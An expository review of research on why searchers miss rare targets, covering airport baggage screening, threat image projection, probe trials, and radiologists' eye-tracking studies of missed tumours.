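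In its 2007 luggage experiments, Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that watching one's own speed adds a second task, and that people may have started searching later instead of searching for longer. Later results weakened their position. Van Wert and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who could correct themselves still often missed some types of rare target. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, found that people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when they had to slow down and could correct their errors.

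Anina Rich and colleagues had already reconciled much of this in 2008. They compared an easy search, for a line that differed in direction from all the others, with a hard one in which people had to examine the shapes more closely. People missed targets more often in both searches when the targets were rare. In the hard search they seemed to give up too soon, while in the easy search they seemed to press the wrong key. In another version, one key was the right answer almost every time, and people sometimes pressed it when they meant to press the other. Spreading the common answers over three keys solved that problem.

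A packed suitcase is hard to search, so hasty key presses probably explain only some of the weapons that screeners miss. Fleck and Mitroff called the link between their task and baggage screening tenuous. They advised that screeners be able to run the belt back when they have second thoughts, and that advice holds whatever share of misses comes from haste.

### What the pooled experiments show

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of the effect so far. It covers 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of low-prevalence searches (1% to 30%) with medium-prevalence searches (40% to 60%). Searchers used a stricter criterion for reporting a target at low prevalence, with an average effect of g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46).

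The measure g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among the participants. It is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets has a stricter criterion than about 96% of people searching for common ones. The change in c itself depends on how much the participants' criteria varied. If their standard deviation was 0.3, a g of −1.8 would mean that c rose by 0.54. That rise would lower the hit rate from 84% to about 68% for a searcher with a d′ of 2 who began at a neutral criterion.

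The average effect on discriminability was g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change. Individual tasks may still differ, since Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find anything from a moderate rise to a large fall. The pooled figures also can't separate the effects of the two thresholds, one for ending a search and one for reporting a weapon. A searcher who stops early answers "clean" for bags containing weapons they never looked at, and the formulas record part of that as a stricter criterion for reporting.

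The shift seemed not to depend on whether the participants were professionals or on what they searched, but this does not establish that it is the same for everyone. There were too few experiments with simple shapes to draw conclusions about them, and an earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz, with 37 effects from 13 publications, had found a smaller shift for simulated baggage. Caruso and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the different set of studies and to their own adjustment for publications that contributed several results.

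Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results or when small studies use different tasks. Caruso and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects. It would take a great many unpublished failures to reverse a shift this large, but the true average could well be smaller than 1.80.

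### Feedback in the laboratory and at the airport

In many experiments, a message after every display tells people whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was larger by 0.97 on the same scale in studies with this feedback, though the interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. The studies with and without feedback also differed in other ways, so direct comparisons are more informative. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), Cox, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, had people search for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% of the displays in one block and 20% in another. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rarer. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but had more false alarms. Other groups have found that the effect depends on feedback when people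 look for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, and the blood cell study found this equally in experts and novices.

Caruso and colleagues think feedback works by teaching people how rare the targets are. At 1% prevalence, a person who clears every display is told they were right 99 times out of 100. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "nothing there" may start to wonder whether they are missing targets.

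Screeners get very little of this confirmation. After clearing a bag, they get feedback only if they missed a weapon image that software had planted in it. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect on the job. But screeners do hear about many of their false alarms, which could also make them more reluctant to flag bags. RTI's *Basic and Applied Science to Improve Airport Security Screening* recommends giving TSA screeners more feedback on their searches. If Caruso and colleagues are right, frequent messages confirming that cleared bags were harmless would be the wrong kind of feedback.

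People can also learn without feedback that targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no feedback, and their miss rate still tripled, perhaps because they knew from the notices what to expect. Airport screeners also know that very few passengers pack guns.

Laboratory experiments may understate the effect because their rare targets are not rare enough. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%. Across all the studies, the shift increased by 0.054 for each additional percentage point between the two prevalence levels. If that linear trend held, going from 1% to 0.1% would add only about 0.05, yet players of the airport game did far worse on items below 0.15% than on those above 1%. Signal detection theory also gives a reason to doubt that the trend is linear. At a d′ of 2, the criterion that minimizes errors rises by about 2.3 as prevalence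 falls from 50% to 1%, and by about another 1.2 as it falls from 1% to 0.1%. Even if people don't follow this rule exactly, they could do much worse on very rare weapons than on the ones in most experiments.

### Wandering minds

All these accounts assume that the searcher is paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, examined how often that is true. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a T of a particular colour among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They gave no feedback, so that people would not blame their errors on mind wandering.

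As usual, people missed more targets when targets were rare, and cleared empty displays faster. They also missed more when they said their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of the misses. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. The data supported it eight to ten times more strongly than models that also included prevalence, and more than a thousand times more strongly than models without mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues had expected mind wandering to explain some of the effect of rarity, and were surprised that in some models it explained nearly all of it.

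Dewis and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their title. They think rarity most likely makes people's minds wander more and also has some direct effect on misses. On a second measure, of how well each model would predict new data, the models that included prevalence scored about the same as those that didn't, and the full model's estimates still showed an effect of prevalence on misses. They add that their questions may have drawn people's attention back to the task, in which case the study underestimated mind wandering.

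The design is another reason to doubt the model comparison. Every model included a separate baseline accuracy for each person. Since each person searched at only one prevalence, those baselines could account for much of the difference between the groups. A model without prevalence could therefore still predict well, even if rarity had a direct effect.

Mind wandering also made people slower to clear empty displays and more likely to report a target that wasn't there, whereas rarity made them faster and reduced false alarms. If rarity worked only by making minds wander, it should have changed speed and false alarms in the same direction as mind wandering did. More misses combined with more false alarms also mean lower discriminability, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss of discriminability across 29 publications.

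The self-reports may also be unreliable, because people may have noticed some of their misses and then decided that they must have been distracted. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment noticed many of their misses without any feedback. This could explain why rarity clearly raised reported mind wandering on displays with a target but not on empty ones, although nobody knew in advance which kind was coming. It can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared when people had found the target. The sample is also small, with only about 36 questions after target displays for each person in the 10% group.

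Mind wandering remains a plausible cause of some misses, since lapses become more frequent during long watches. But there is much broader evidence for a shift in the criterion, which, unlike mind wandering, also explains why false alarms fall.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A stronger test of mind wandering would have the same people search at both prevalence levels, so that differences in how much people's minds usually wander could not hide the effect. Dewis and colleagues suggest detecting mind wandering from eye movements or bodily signals instead of asking people about it, and repeating their experiment with and without the questions. They also want tests with more realistic images, since people whose minds are wandering may still pick out a T but overlook a weapon buried in a suitcase.

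Varying how obvious the weapons are, as in the psychometric curves for long watches, would help distinguish lapses of attention from a stricter criterion, because lapses would make people miss even a pistol lying flat in an otherwise empty bag. An eye tracker could show whether the searcher had stopped before looking at the weapon, and a correction key would recover the misses caused by pressing the wrong key.

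Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of plainly visible targets. In an earlier study, people who missed a target were usually no more likely to miss it when they saw the same display again, so the display itself was seldom the cause. Wolfe and Choi therefore ask whether searchers pass through error-prone states. If attention drifts for many seconds at a time, misses should cluster, and answers on the target-free displays around them should be slow. Fleck and Mitroff found that people answered faster before a miss, which looks more like haste than drifting attention, but their study had only 20 rare tools per person.

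## Planting test weapons in the luggage queue

Regulators in many countries require airports to test screeners on the job by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Airports use this system, called threat image projection, mainly to train screeners and to measure how many weapons they find. Screeners also see weapons more often as a result, which might directly reduce the low-prevalence effect.

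### How the tests work

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the usual system in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software picks some bags at random and takes an image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library. It chooses a position and angle for the weapon, then merges it with the image of the bag. To make the result look real, the software has to adjust the weapon's colour and brightness to suit its material and the objects that overlap it. The screener flags or clears the bag as usual, and the system then reveals that the weapon was a test.

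Some systems instead show a ready-made image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. Staff can check these images for flaws in advance, but the method works only where screeners can't see the real bag.

The software records every response, and a screener's hit rate is the share of planted weapons they flag. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate have to take extra training and pass a test before they go back to the X-ray. American screeners also have to retrain if their monthly results are too low, but the results are secret. The hit rate leaves out false alarms, so a screener can raise it by flagging more bags.

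### Frequent weapons in short bursts

In a 2007 luggage experiment, Wolfe's group raised the hit rate for rare weapons by inserting bursts of bags in which weapons were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment. People first practiced on 300 bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this search. Half the bags in each burst contained a weapon, and people learned whether they had been right about each bag.

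With the bursts in place, people did not miss a larger share of the rare weapons than of the frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their d′, which measures how well they could tell weapons from harmless items, stayed about the same. The bursts made people more willing to report a weapon, but no better at recognising one.

Constant feedback tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, but in this study people got feedback only during the bursts. Caruso and colleagues think that people therefore judged how common weapons were from the bursts and kept expecting them at that rate afterwards. Threat image projection has the same advantage when screeners get feedback only on planted weapons.

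Bursts also seem to affect professionals. The newly trained TSA officers whom Wolfe's group tested were still more willing to flag bags in the final block, after weapons had become rare again. Their d′ rose as well, though practice could explain part of that. In 2011 Wolfe and other researchers had reported the same two changes in laboratory staff checking slides for cervical cancer. Chen and Howe add that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

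### Scattering the tests through the queue

A checkpoint can't easily stop for a burst of 40 test bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Mark Becker and three colleagues at Michigan State University examined whether single tests, or probes, scattered through the queue would work as well.

In the first of four experiments, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. Each student did a control block of 250 displays, with a T in 10% of them and no feedback. Each also did a block with 50 extra displays. For about half of the students, the extra displays came together in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the others, the extra displays were scattered at random and all contained a T. After each extra display, students saw a message stating whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the T if there was one.

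The researchers scored only the ordinary displays. Both arrangements raised the hit rate by similar amounts, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also spent longer on empty displays before clearing them, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. The scattered version included twice as many extra targets, so the experiment doesn't show that a scattered probe helps as much as a target in a burst. The practical advantage of scattered probes is that an employer can see when a reviewer's performance drops during a shift.

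These probes were frequent. There was one for every five ordinary displays, and none of the four experiments tried a much lower rate.

### Probes help with the targets they resemble

The second experiment tested whether probes for one kind of target also help people find another. The 160 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In the control block, each letter appeared in 10% of 150 displays. The other block added 50 scattered probes and varied how many showed each letter. The table gives the gain in hit rate, measured in standard deviations of the individual gains, and how common the letter was with the probes included.

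| Share of probes showing the letter | Displays with the letter, probes included | Gain in hit rate for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

A letter that never appeared in the probes gained nothing, and the small fall in the first row could easily be chance. (The middle row combines both letters, which makes each person's score steadier and the standardised gain larger than it would otherwise be.)

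Wolfe's group had seen something similar in 2007. According to Chen and Howe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. The match does not have to be exact, since the 2007 bursts worked even though their guns and knives were different examples from those in the ordinary bags.

Eye tracking in the third experiment helped to explain this selectivity. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters, and 80% of the probes showed one of the two targets. The hit rate rose from 68.0% in the control block to 75.6% in the block with probes. The share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. By subtraction, the share that they looked at but failed to report fell only from about 14% to 12%, which was not a reliable change. Most of the improvement therefore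 came from students looking at more of the targets.

Students did this by changing which letters they checked first. For roughly the first 12 fixations, they favoured letters that resembled the frequently probed target, so if most of the probes showed an O, they tended to check the Qs before the Ls. They didn't search more of the display. They inspected about 16.5 letters before clearing an empty display in the control block and 16.8 in the other, and took about the same time. The longer search times in the other three experiments suggest that probes can also make people search for longer.

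This is a serious limitation at a checkpoint, because weapons vary far more in appearance than two letters do. A library full of pistol images might draw screeners' eyes toward pistol-like shapes but do little to help them find explosives. People can also search by category, so a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might improve detection of weapons in general, though Becker's group regards that as an open question.

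### Feedback or familiarity

The fourth experiment compared probes with and without feedback. Eighty-one students again searched for a T or an O, and 80% of the probes contained one of these letters. For 38 students, nothing distinguished the probes from the ordinary displays.

| Target | Hit rate without probes | Hit rate with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Shown in 20% of probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |

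These figures combine students who did and did not receive feedback. For the frequently probed letter, the gain was almost the same in both groups, at 0.55 and 0.54 standard deviations. Becker's group concludes that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. A probe without feedback is in effect another target, so this result is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

Feedback may matter more for targets that appear in few probes. The less common letter gained 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and almost nothing without it. Without feedback, people miss about 30% of probes, and a probe they don't notice can't make its target seem more common. However, the statistical tests did not confirm that feedback changed the benefit of probes.

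The researchers also recommend feedback because students who received it found 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% for those who didn't. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes the control block, where nobody received feedback. The two groups may have differed from the start, or the effect of feedback may have carried over into the control block for students who did the block with probes first.

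### The cost in false alarms

Ts and Os are easy to recognise once someone looks at them. Students raised so few false alarms in all four experiments that the researchers could not calculate d′ and would have had difficulty detecting a greater willingness to report targets.

Chen and Howe used harder targets. In their second experiment, people looked for faint disks with fuzzy edges, which stood for malignant tumours, and ignored disks with sharp edges. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. Adding images with planted targets, with feedback, raised this to 44%, and the searchers knew why the extra images were there. They compared this arrangement with the double screening used by an Australian breast screening service. The hit rate was probably higher with the planted targets, but the false alarm rate was almost three times as high, at about 20%, and d′ was no better. Chen and Howe advised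 against a clinical trial.

The comparison had only 13 or 14 searchers in each arrangement, and the rules for reviewing their reports also differed, so the planted targets may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that planting test weapons could send many more harmless bags to a hand search when the weapons are hard to tell from ordinary objects.

Becker's group cites research in which threat detection rates rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the tests made the job more engaging. However, airports that adopt a system early may differ from the rest in other ways, and because the American data are secret, it is hard for outsiders to learn which kinds of planted weapon, and how many, work best.

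### Changing how people search

Other remedies try to make people search more thoroughly without adding targets. A forced delay before answering did not remove the effect in Wolfe's luggage experiments. In 2010 Kunar and colleagues showed people each display in two halves to encourage them to search each half properly, but people still missed rare targets. Becker's group reports that filming searchers helped them find more targets overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common ones. Showing searchers which areas they had yet to look at did not help, and experiments with two searchers have given mixed results.

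Even getting people to look at more items may not overcome the effect of rarity. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, mixed a search for Ts with a task of judging whether numbers were odd or even. Concentrating on small numbers instead of large ones made people look at more items in the searches, but rarity did just as much harm.

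Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, these instructions eliminated the low-prevalence effect, which remained strong when people searched normally.

A checkpoint can't use the method as it stands, because a screener would name a suspicious object in every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step in 2025, in which people said whether the item they had picked as most like the target really was one. The low-prevalence effect returned in this second answer. Even after picking out the most suspicious object, people evidently still demand more evidence before reporting it when targets are rare.

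### Changing how much people care

Earlier experiments reduced the effect with money, either by rewarding correct answers and penalising misses or by paying more for rare targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to get similar results without money. In most of their five experiments, people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. There were 20 people in each group.

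After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Both figures were invented. This group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion fell, while their d′ did not reliably change. Another group read that they were doing better than average, and they searched no differently from people who received no feedback. The people who were told they were doing badly searched longest before clearing an image, yet rated their own effort and motivation lowest.

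Kunar and colleagues then tried to limit false alarms by giving participants made-up bad results for those too. False alarms still rose, and this time misses did not reliably fall.

Honest encouragement had mixed effects. People who signed a promise to do their best missed fewer Ts in a letter search, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The same promise made no difference with mammograms. However, people who read a passage about the harm of missed cancers missed fewer cancers in mammograms than people who read a neutral text. Their criterion was more lenient, but false alarms did not measurably increase. With 20 people per group, a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

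Nobody yet knows how long such effects last among people who do the job every day. Staff also have to believe invented feedback for it to work, and Kunar and colleagues did not check whether their participants believed it.

### Estimating the misses

Planted weapons can also show an employer roughly how many real ones are getting through. Suppose a reviewer catches 42 of 60 seeded items and finds 7 real signals in the same queue. The hit rate on the seeded items is 42/60, or 70%. If it is the same for real signals, then

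real signals in the queue ≈ 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10

and the reviewer has missed about three.

Sixty items give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 80% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions), which would put the number of real signals between about 9 and 12. Chance also affects how many of the real signals the reviewer finds, which widens the range further. Even if the hit rate were exactly 70%, seven finds would be compatible with a queue that held anywhere from 7 to 16 real signals.

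Planting more items reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. Estimating a hit rate of 70% to within five percentage points either way would take about 320 items. Individual screeners can also fail by chance. If an airport set its minimum at 70% and gave each screener 60 tests a month, a screener with a true hit rate of 75% would fail about one month in seven.

A larger problem is the assumption that seeded and real signals are equally hard to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested how realistic planted weapons look by asking 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images from its machines. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon lay among loose items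 in a tray, but 8% when it was inside a bag.

Unrealistic tests are probably easier. Among images with the weapon in a bag, the less plausible ones tended to show weapons that the airport's screeners missed less often over the year, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). The screeners caught 88% of planted weapons on average, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate the hit rate for real ones.

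If 20 of the 60 seeded items look fake and the reviewer catches all 20, the other 22 catches come from 40 realistic items, a hit rate of 55%. At that rate, seven real finds would suggest nearly 13 real signals, with almost six missed instead of three. Reviewers who learn to recognise tests may also start looking for flaws in the images, which real weapons don't have, instead of looking for weapons.

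Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider these inflated scores suitable for studies that compare screeners, because screeners who catch more planted weapons also do better in a separate certification test. They recommend putting more of the planted weapons inside bags, while keeping some in trays so that screeners keep paying attention to trays.

Even perfectly realistic tests could give misleading results if the probe experiments apply to weapons. Planting makes people better at finding the kinds of target that are planted, so the hit rate on those kinds will overestimate the hit rate on kinds that are left out. An airport could check for this by occasionally planting an unfamiliar kind of weapon and scoring those tests separately.

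## Radiologists' eye movements and the tumours they miss

Since the 1970s, researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes to study whether they looked directly at the tumours they missed or never searched that part of the image. A screener's score on planted weapons does not show which of these happened when they missed a weapon.

An eye tracker films the eye and calculates where on the screen the person is looking. Before the test, the person looks at a few dots in known positions so the software can match the camera's view of the eye to places on the screen. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman used a tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. Software separates the readings into fixations and the jumps between them. Researchers can then add up the time a person spent fixating on or near one spot, which they call dwell time.

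Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody (1978) sorted the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays by how long the radiologists had looked at them, known as dwell time. A nodule is a small, roundish spot that may be an early cancer. A radiologist counted as having looked at a nodule if they fixated within 2.8 degrees of it, or nearly three centimetres on a screen at desk distance. A dwell time of 600 milliseconds separated short looks from long ones. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives both cut-offs.

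| Type of miss | Eye record | Presumed cause | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | No fixation near the nodule | The reader never looked there | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Less than 600 milliseconds near it | The reader did not pick it out from the background | About 25% |
| Decision error | More than 600 milliseconds near it | The reader noticed it but judged it harmless | About 45% |

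The radiologists had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. A more complete search of the film would have helped mainly with the other 30%.

### Guessing thoughts from dwell time

The tracker records only where the eyes rest and for how long, so the causes in the table are guesses. A radiologist might spend a second examining a rib that crosses a nodule without noticing the nodule, which Kundel's rule would wrongly classify as a decision error. Another might see the nodule at once, take it for an old scar and move on after 300 milliseconds, which the rule would wrongly classify as a recognition error.

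*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* also points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so no single time cut-off suits them all. Distance raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that someone looking two degrees away from a letter might identify it if it is bright but not if it is faint, so they measured how close people's eyes came to each missed target instead of applying one fixed radius.

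Researchers have also used different cut-offs to separate recognition errors from decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the limit for recognition errors at about half a second, while Trafton Drew and colleagues used one second for CT scans. A nodule that a reader looks at for 800 milliseconds but doesn't report is therefore a decision error under Kundel's half-second limit and a recognition error under Drew's one-second limit. The share of missed nodules that readers never looked at is easier to compare between experiments, though it still depends on how close to a nodule the eyes must come to count as looking at it.

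### Scanners and drillers

A chest CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, or slices, that the radiologist scrolls through. In *Scanners and Drillers* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search such scans for nodules, and tracked where they looked on each slice. Most radiologists used one of two strategies. Scanners searched one whole level of the lung before moving to the next. Drillers kept their eyes on a small region while scrolling quickly through the depth of the lung, then did the same in another region.

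The drillers found more nodules than the scanners, covered more of the lung and left fewer nodules unfixated. Drilling may help because it makes nodules stand out. A blood vessel can look like a nodule on a single slice, but during scrolling the vessel continues from slice to slice, while the nodule appears and soon vanishes. *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images* gives some support for this idea. It compared readers' fixations with computed maps of what stood out in still slices and during scrolling. Drillers' fixations matched the scrolling maps better, and scanners' matched the still ones better. The nodules that readers found also stood out more than those they missed.

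This doesn't show that drilling caused the higher hit rate, because the radiologists chose their own strategies. Few of them were scanners, and the drillers may have been more used to CT scans or better at finding nodules. A stronger test would assign the strategies at random and give everyone time to practise.

In another CT study, covered by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists who searched more of the lung also tended to find more nodules. The researchers counted everything within 50 pixels of a radiologist's gaze as searched. The 13 radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung tissue, in a little over three minutes. Yet they each looked near 55% to 91% of the 157 nodules, so something must have drawn their eyes to them. They found 30% to 73% of all the nodules.

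Readers often looked near a nodule without reporting it. One reader looked near 100 of the 157 nodules and reported 47. At that rate, looking near all 157 would have raised the total to only 74. Another reader looked near 124 and reported 103, or 83%. If the first reader had recognised nodules at that rate, they would have reported 83 of the 100 they had already looked near.

The mix of errors also changes with the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, decision errors are the most common type on chest X-rays, but Drew's group found relatively few on CT scans. When readers follow a computer-generated flight through the colon, they make mostly recognition errors and almost no search errors. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images, readers missed tiny calcium deposits through search and recognition errors equally often,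 and missed masses mainly through recognition errors.

Researchers disagree about how often CT readers miss nodules because they never look directly at them. In a 2011 conference abstract, Drew, Vo and colleagues reported that this happened frequently. They suggested that people who pause on a slice while scrolling may overestimate how thoroughly they have searched it. But *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of detection research, concludes that readers seldom missed a nodule without looking at it at all. The low number of decision errors in Drew's work is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had inserted the nodules themselves and thought these might have been easy to identify, and because a one-second cut-off counts some decision errors as recognition errors.

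### Looking without seeing

In 2013 Drew, Melissa Vo and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists did not report it. The eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while focusing on something else. The radiologists were looking for nodules and had no reason to expect a gorilla, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often they miss tumours. The experiment is more relevant to incidental findings, such as a broken rib on a scan for cancer. Even that comparison is loose, because radiologists know such findings turn up.

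People also fail to see things they are looking for. In *Fixated but Failed to See*, Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell (2026) had people search for easily recognisable objects and let them look back at examples of the targets whenever they liked, so they were unlikely to miss a target because they had forgotten or misjudged it. They still failed to recognise the target in 26.2% of their looks at one. The rate was higher for greyscale pictures, at 31.8%, and people and animals were harder to recognise than inanimate objects. Nir and colleagues report that the rate in other experiments has ranged from 2% to 34%, depending partly on how rare the targets were and how much they stood out.

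These rates describe single looks, and a person who looks again may still find the target. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, describe recordings of specialists reading mammograms. When a specialist's eyes rested about one degree from a sign of cancer, the next fixation landed on it only about half the time. The specialists' eyes usually came back to the area later, so they missed fewer than half the cancers.

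### After the first find

A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an image is less likely to find a second. Researchers measure this by comparing how often radiologists find an abnormality when it is the only one in the image with how often they find it after finding another in the same image. Radiologists called the effect "satisfaction of search", on the theory that people were satisfied with their first find and stopped looking. Many researchers now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

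Eye-tracking records suggest that stopping the search early is not the main reason radiologists miss further abnormalities after finding one. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes a study by Samuel and colleagues in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition errors increased by 20% when there was more than one target. After readers find something as serious as a major fracture, all the abnormalities they then miss can be ones they looked at.

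Another explanation is that remembering where the first find is and what it means may leave the radiologist less attention for the rest of the image. The find may also lead them to expect more of the same, so that someone who has just found a nodule keeps looking for nodules and overlooks a fracture. Entering the first find in the report straight away might help if the problem is memory, but a separate search for each kind of abnormality would be more useful if the problem is expectation.

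### Chance misses and repeatable ones

Readers who miss a target through a brief lapse of attention have a good chance of finding it on a second look, but if they miss it because it blends into the background, they will probably miss it again. Wolfe and colleagues separated these causes by showing people the same displays twice, mixed in with many others. In the harder of their two experiments, 21 people searched for a T among Ls that closely resembled it.

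Let P₁ and P₂ be the miss rates on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ the share of targets missed both times. Then

if every miss is due to chance: P₁₂ = P₁ × P₂

if every miss is repeatable: P₁₂ = the smaller of P₁ and P₂

In displays of 18 letters, people missed 41% of the Ts the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. They would have missed 15% both times if misses were due to chance alone and 36% if misses were fully repeatable, so the result is much closer to chance. Wolfe and colleagues made the same comparison for each person and estimated that about 20% of misses were repeatable. In displays of 36 letters, the estimate was 11%.

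In the other experiment, crowding the letters together made people miss more Ts. They missed 31% of the Ts in tight clusters and 22% of those that stood apart. Wolfe and colleagues estimated that 30% of the misses in clusters were repeatable, so most were still due to chance. They suggest that people take in only some of the letters around each fixation, and that they are more likely to miss a crowded T.

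These estimates could arise even if every T was possible to find. Suppose people miss the T 60% of the time in half of the displays and 20% in the other half. They miss 40% of the Ts on each showing and 20% on both, which the method would count as about 17% repeatable misses. But people would still find each T on some showings, and a third look would find some of the Ts they missed on the first two.

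In an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, the letters varied in brightness and lay on a mottled background like the texture of a breast X-ray. More of the misses were repeatable, mainly because people kept missing the faint Ts.

Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, tested whether repeated misses were due to the target or the whole display. Their 22 participants saw each display twice. Some displays had two bright Ts, and others had one bright T and one faint T. Participants missed a T on both showings of 4.8% of the displays with two bright Ts and 17.8% of those with a faint T. In the mixed displays, they missed the same T both times in 12.8% of displays, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. They missed a different T each time in 4.9%, close to the 4% expected by chance. If the whole display had been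 the problem, these switches should also have been more common than chance would predict.

All these experiments used letters, and Wolfe and colleagues say that similar tests with more natural images are still needed. If the results hold for tumours, a second look will find many of the obvious ones missed the first time, but fewer of the faint ones.

### Showing people where they have not looked

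When targets are rare, quitting the search sooner should make people miss more targets they never looked at, and requiring more evidence before reporting a target should make them miss more that they did look at. In 2016 Chad Peltier and Mark Becker tracked people's eyes while they searched for a target that appeared in 10% of displays. In 76% of misses, people had never looked at the target, and in the other 24% they had looked at it but not reported it.

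That figure may not apply to tumours. Search errors made up about 30% of the misses in Kundel's chest X-ray study. They made up just over half in the control block of the later experiment in which Becker's group planted extra letters. A nodule can remain ambiguous even after a long look, but a T is easy to identify once someone looks at it, so a large share of the missed Ts will be ones nobody looked at.

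If people miss rare targets mainly because they don't look at them, showing them which areas they haven't searched might help. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tested several ways of doing this, again with targets in 10% of the displays. About 41 students per condition looked for either the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures or a T among Ls. A see-through grey veil marked which areas they had searched.

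| Target | How the veil worked | Hit rate without and with feedback | False alarm rate without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo | Lifted from an area when the student looked there | 65.3%, 75.5% | 15.2%, 11.6% |
| Waldo | Covered an area after the student left it | 65.9%, 53.4% | 9.2%, 10.0% |
| Waldo | Lifted from one area after another automatically | 71.0%, 59.1% | 21.9%, 27.0% |
| T | Covered an area after the student left it | 34.7%, 32.2% | 2.3%, 3.2% |
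| T | Lifted from an area when the student looked there | 34.7%, 36.9% | 2.3%, 6.4% |

The first version gave only weak evidence that the feedback worked. Students found Waldo more often and searched for about 38 seconds before clearing a picture, rather than 31, but these results were only about 2.5 times as likely if the feedback worked as if it had no effect. With letters, the same kind of veil again made students search longer but did not improve their overall accuracy.

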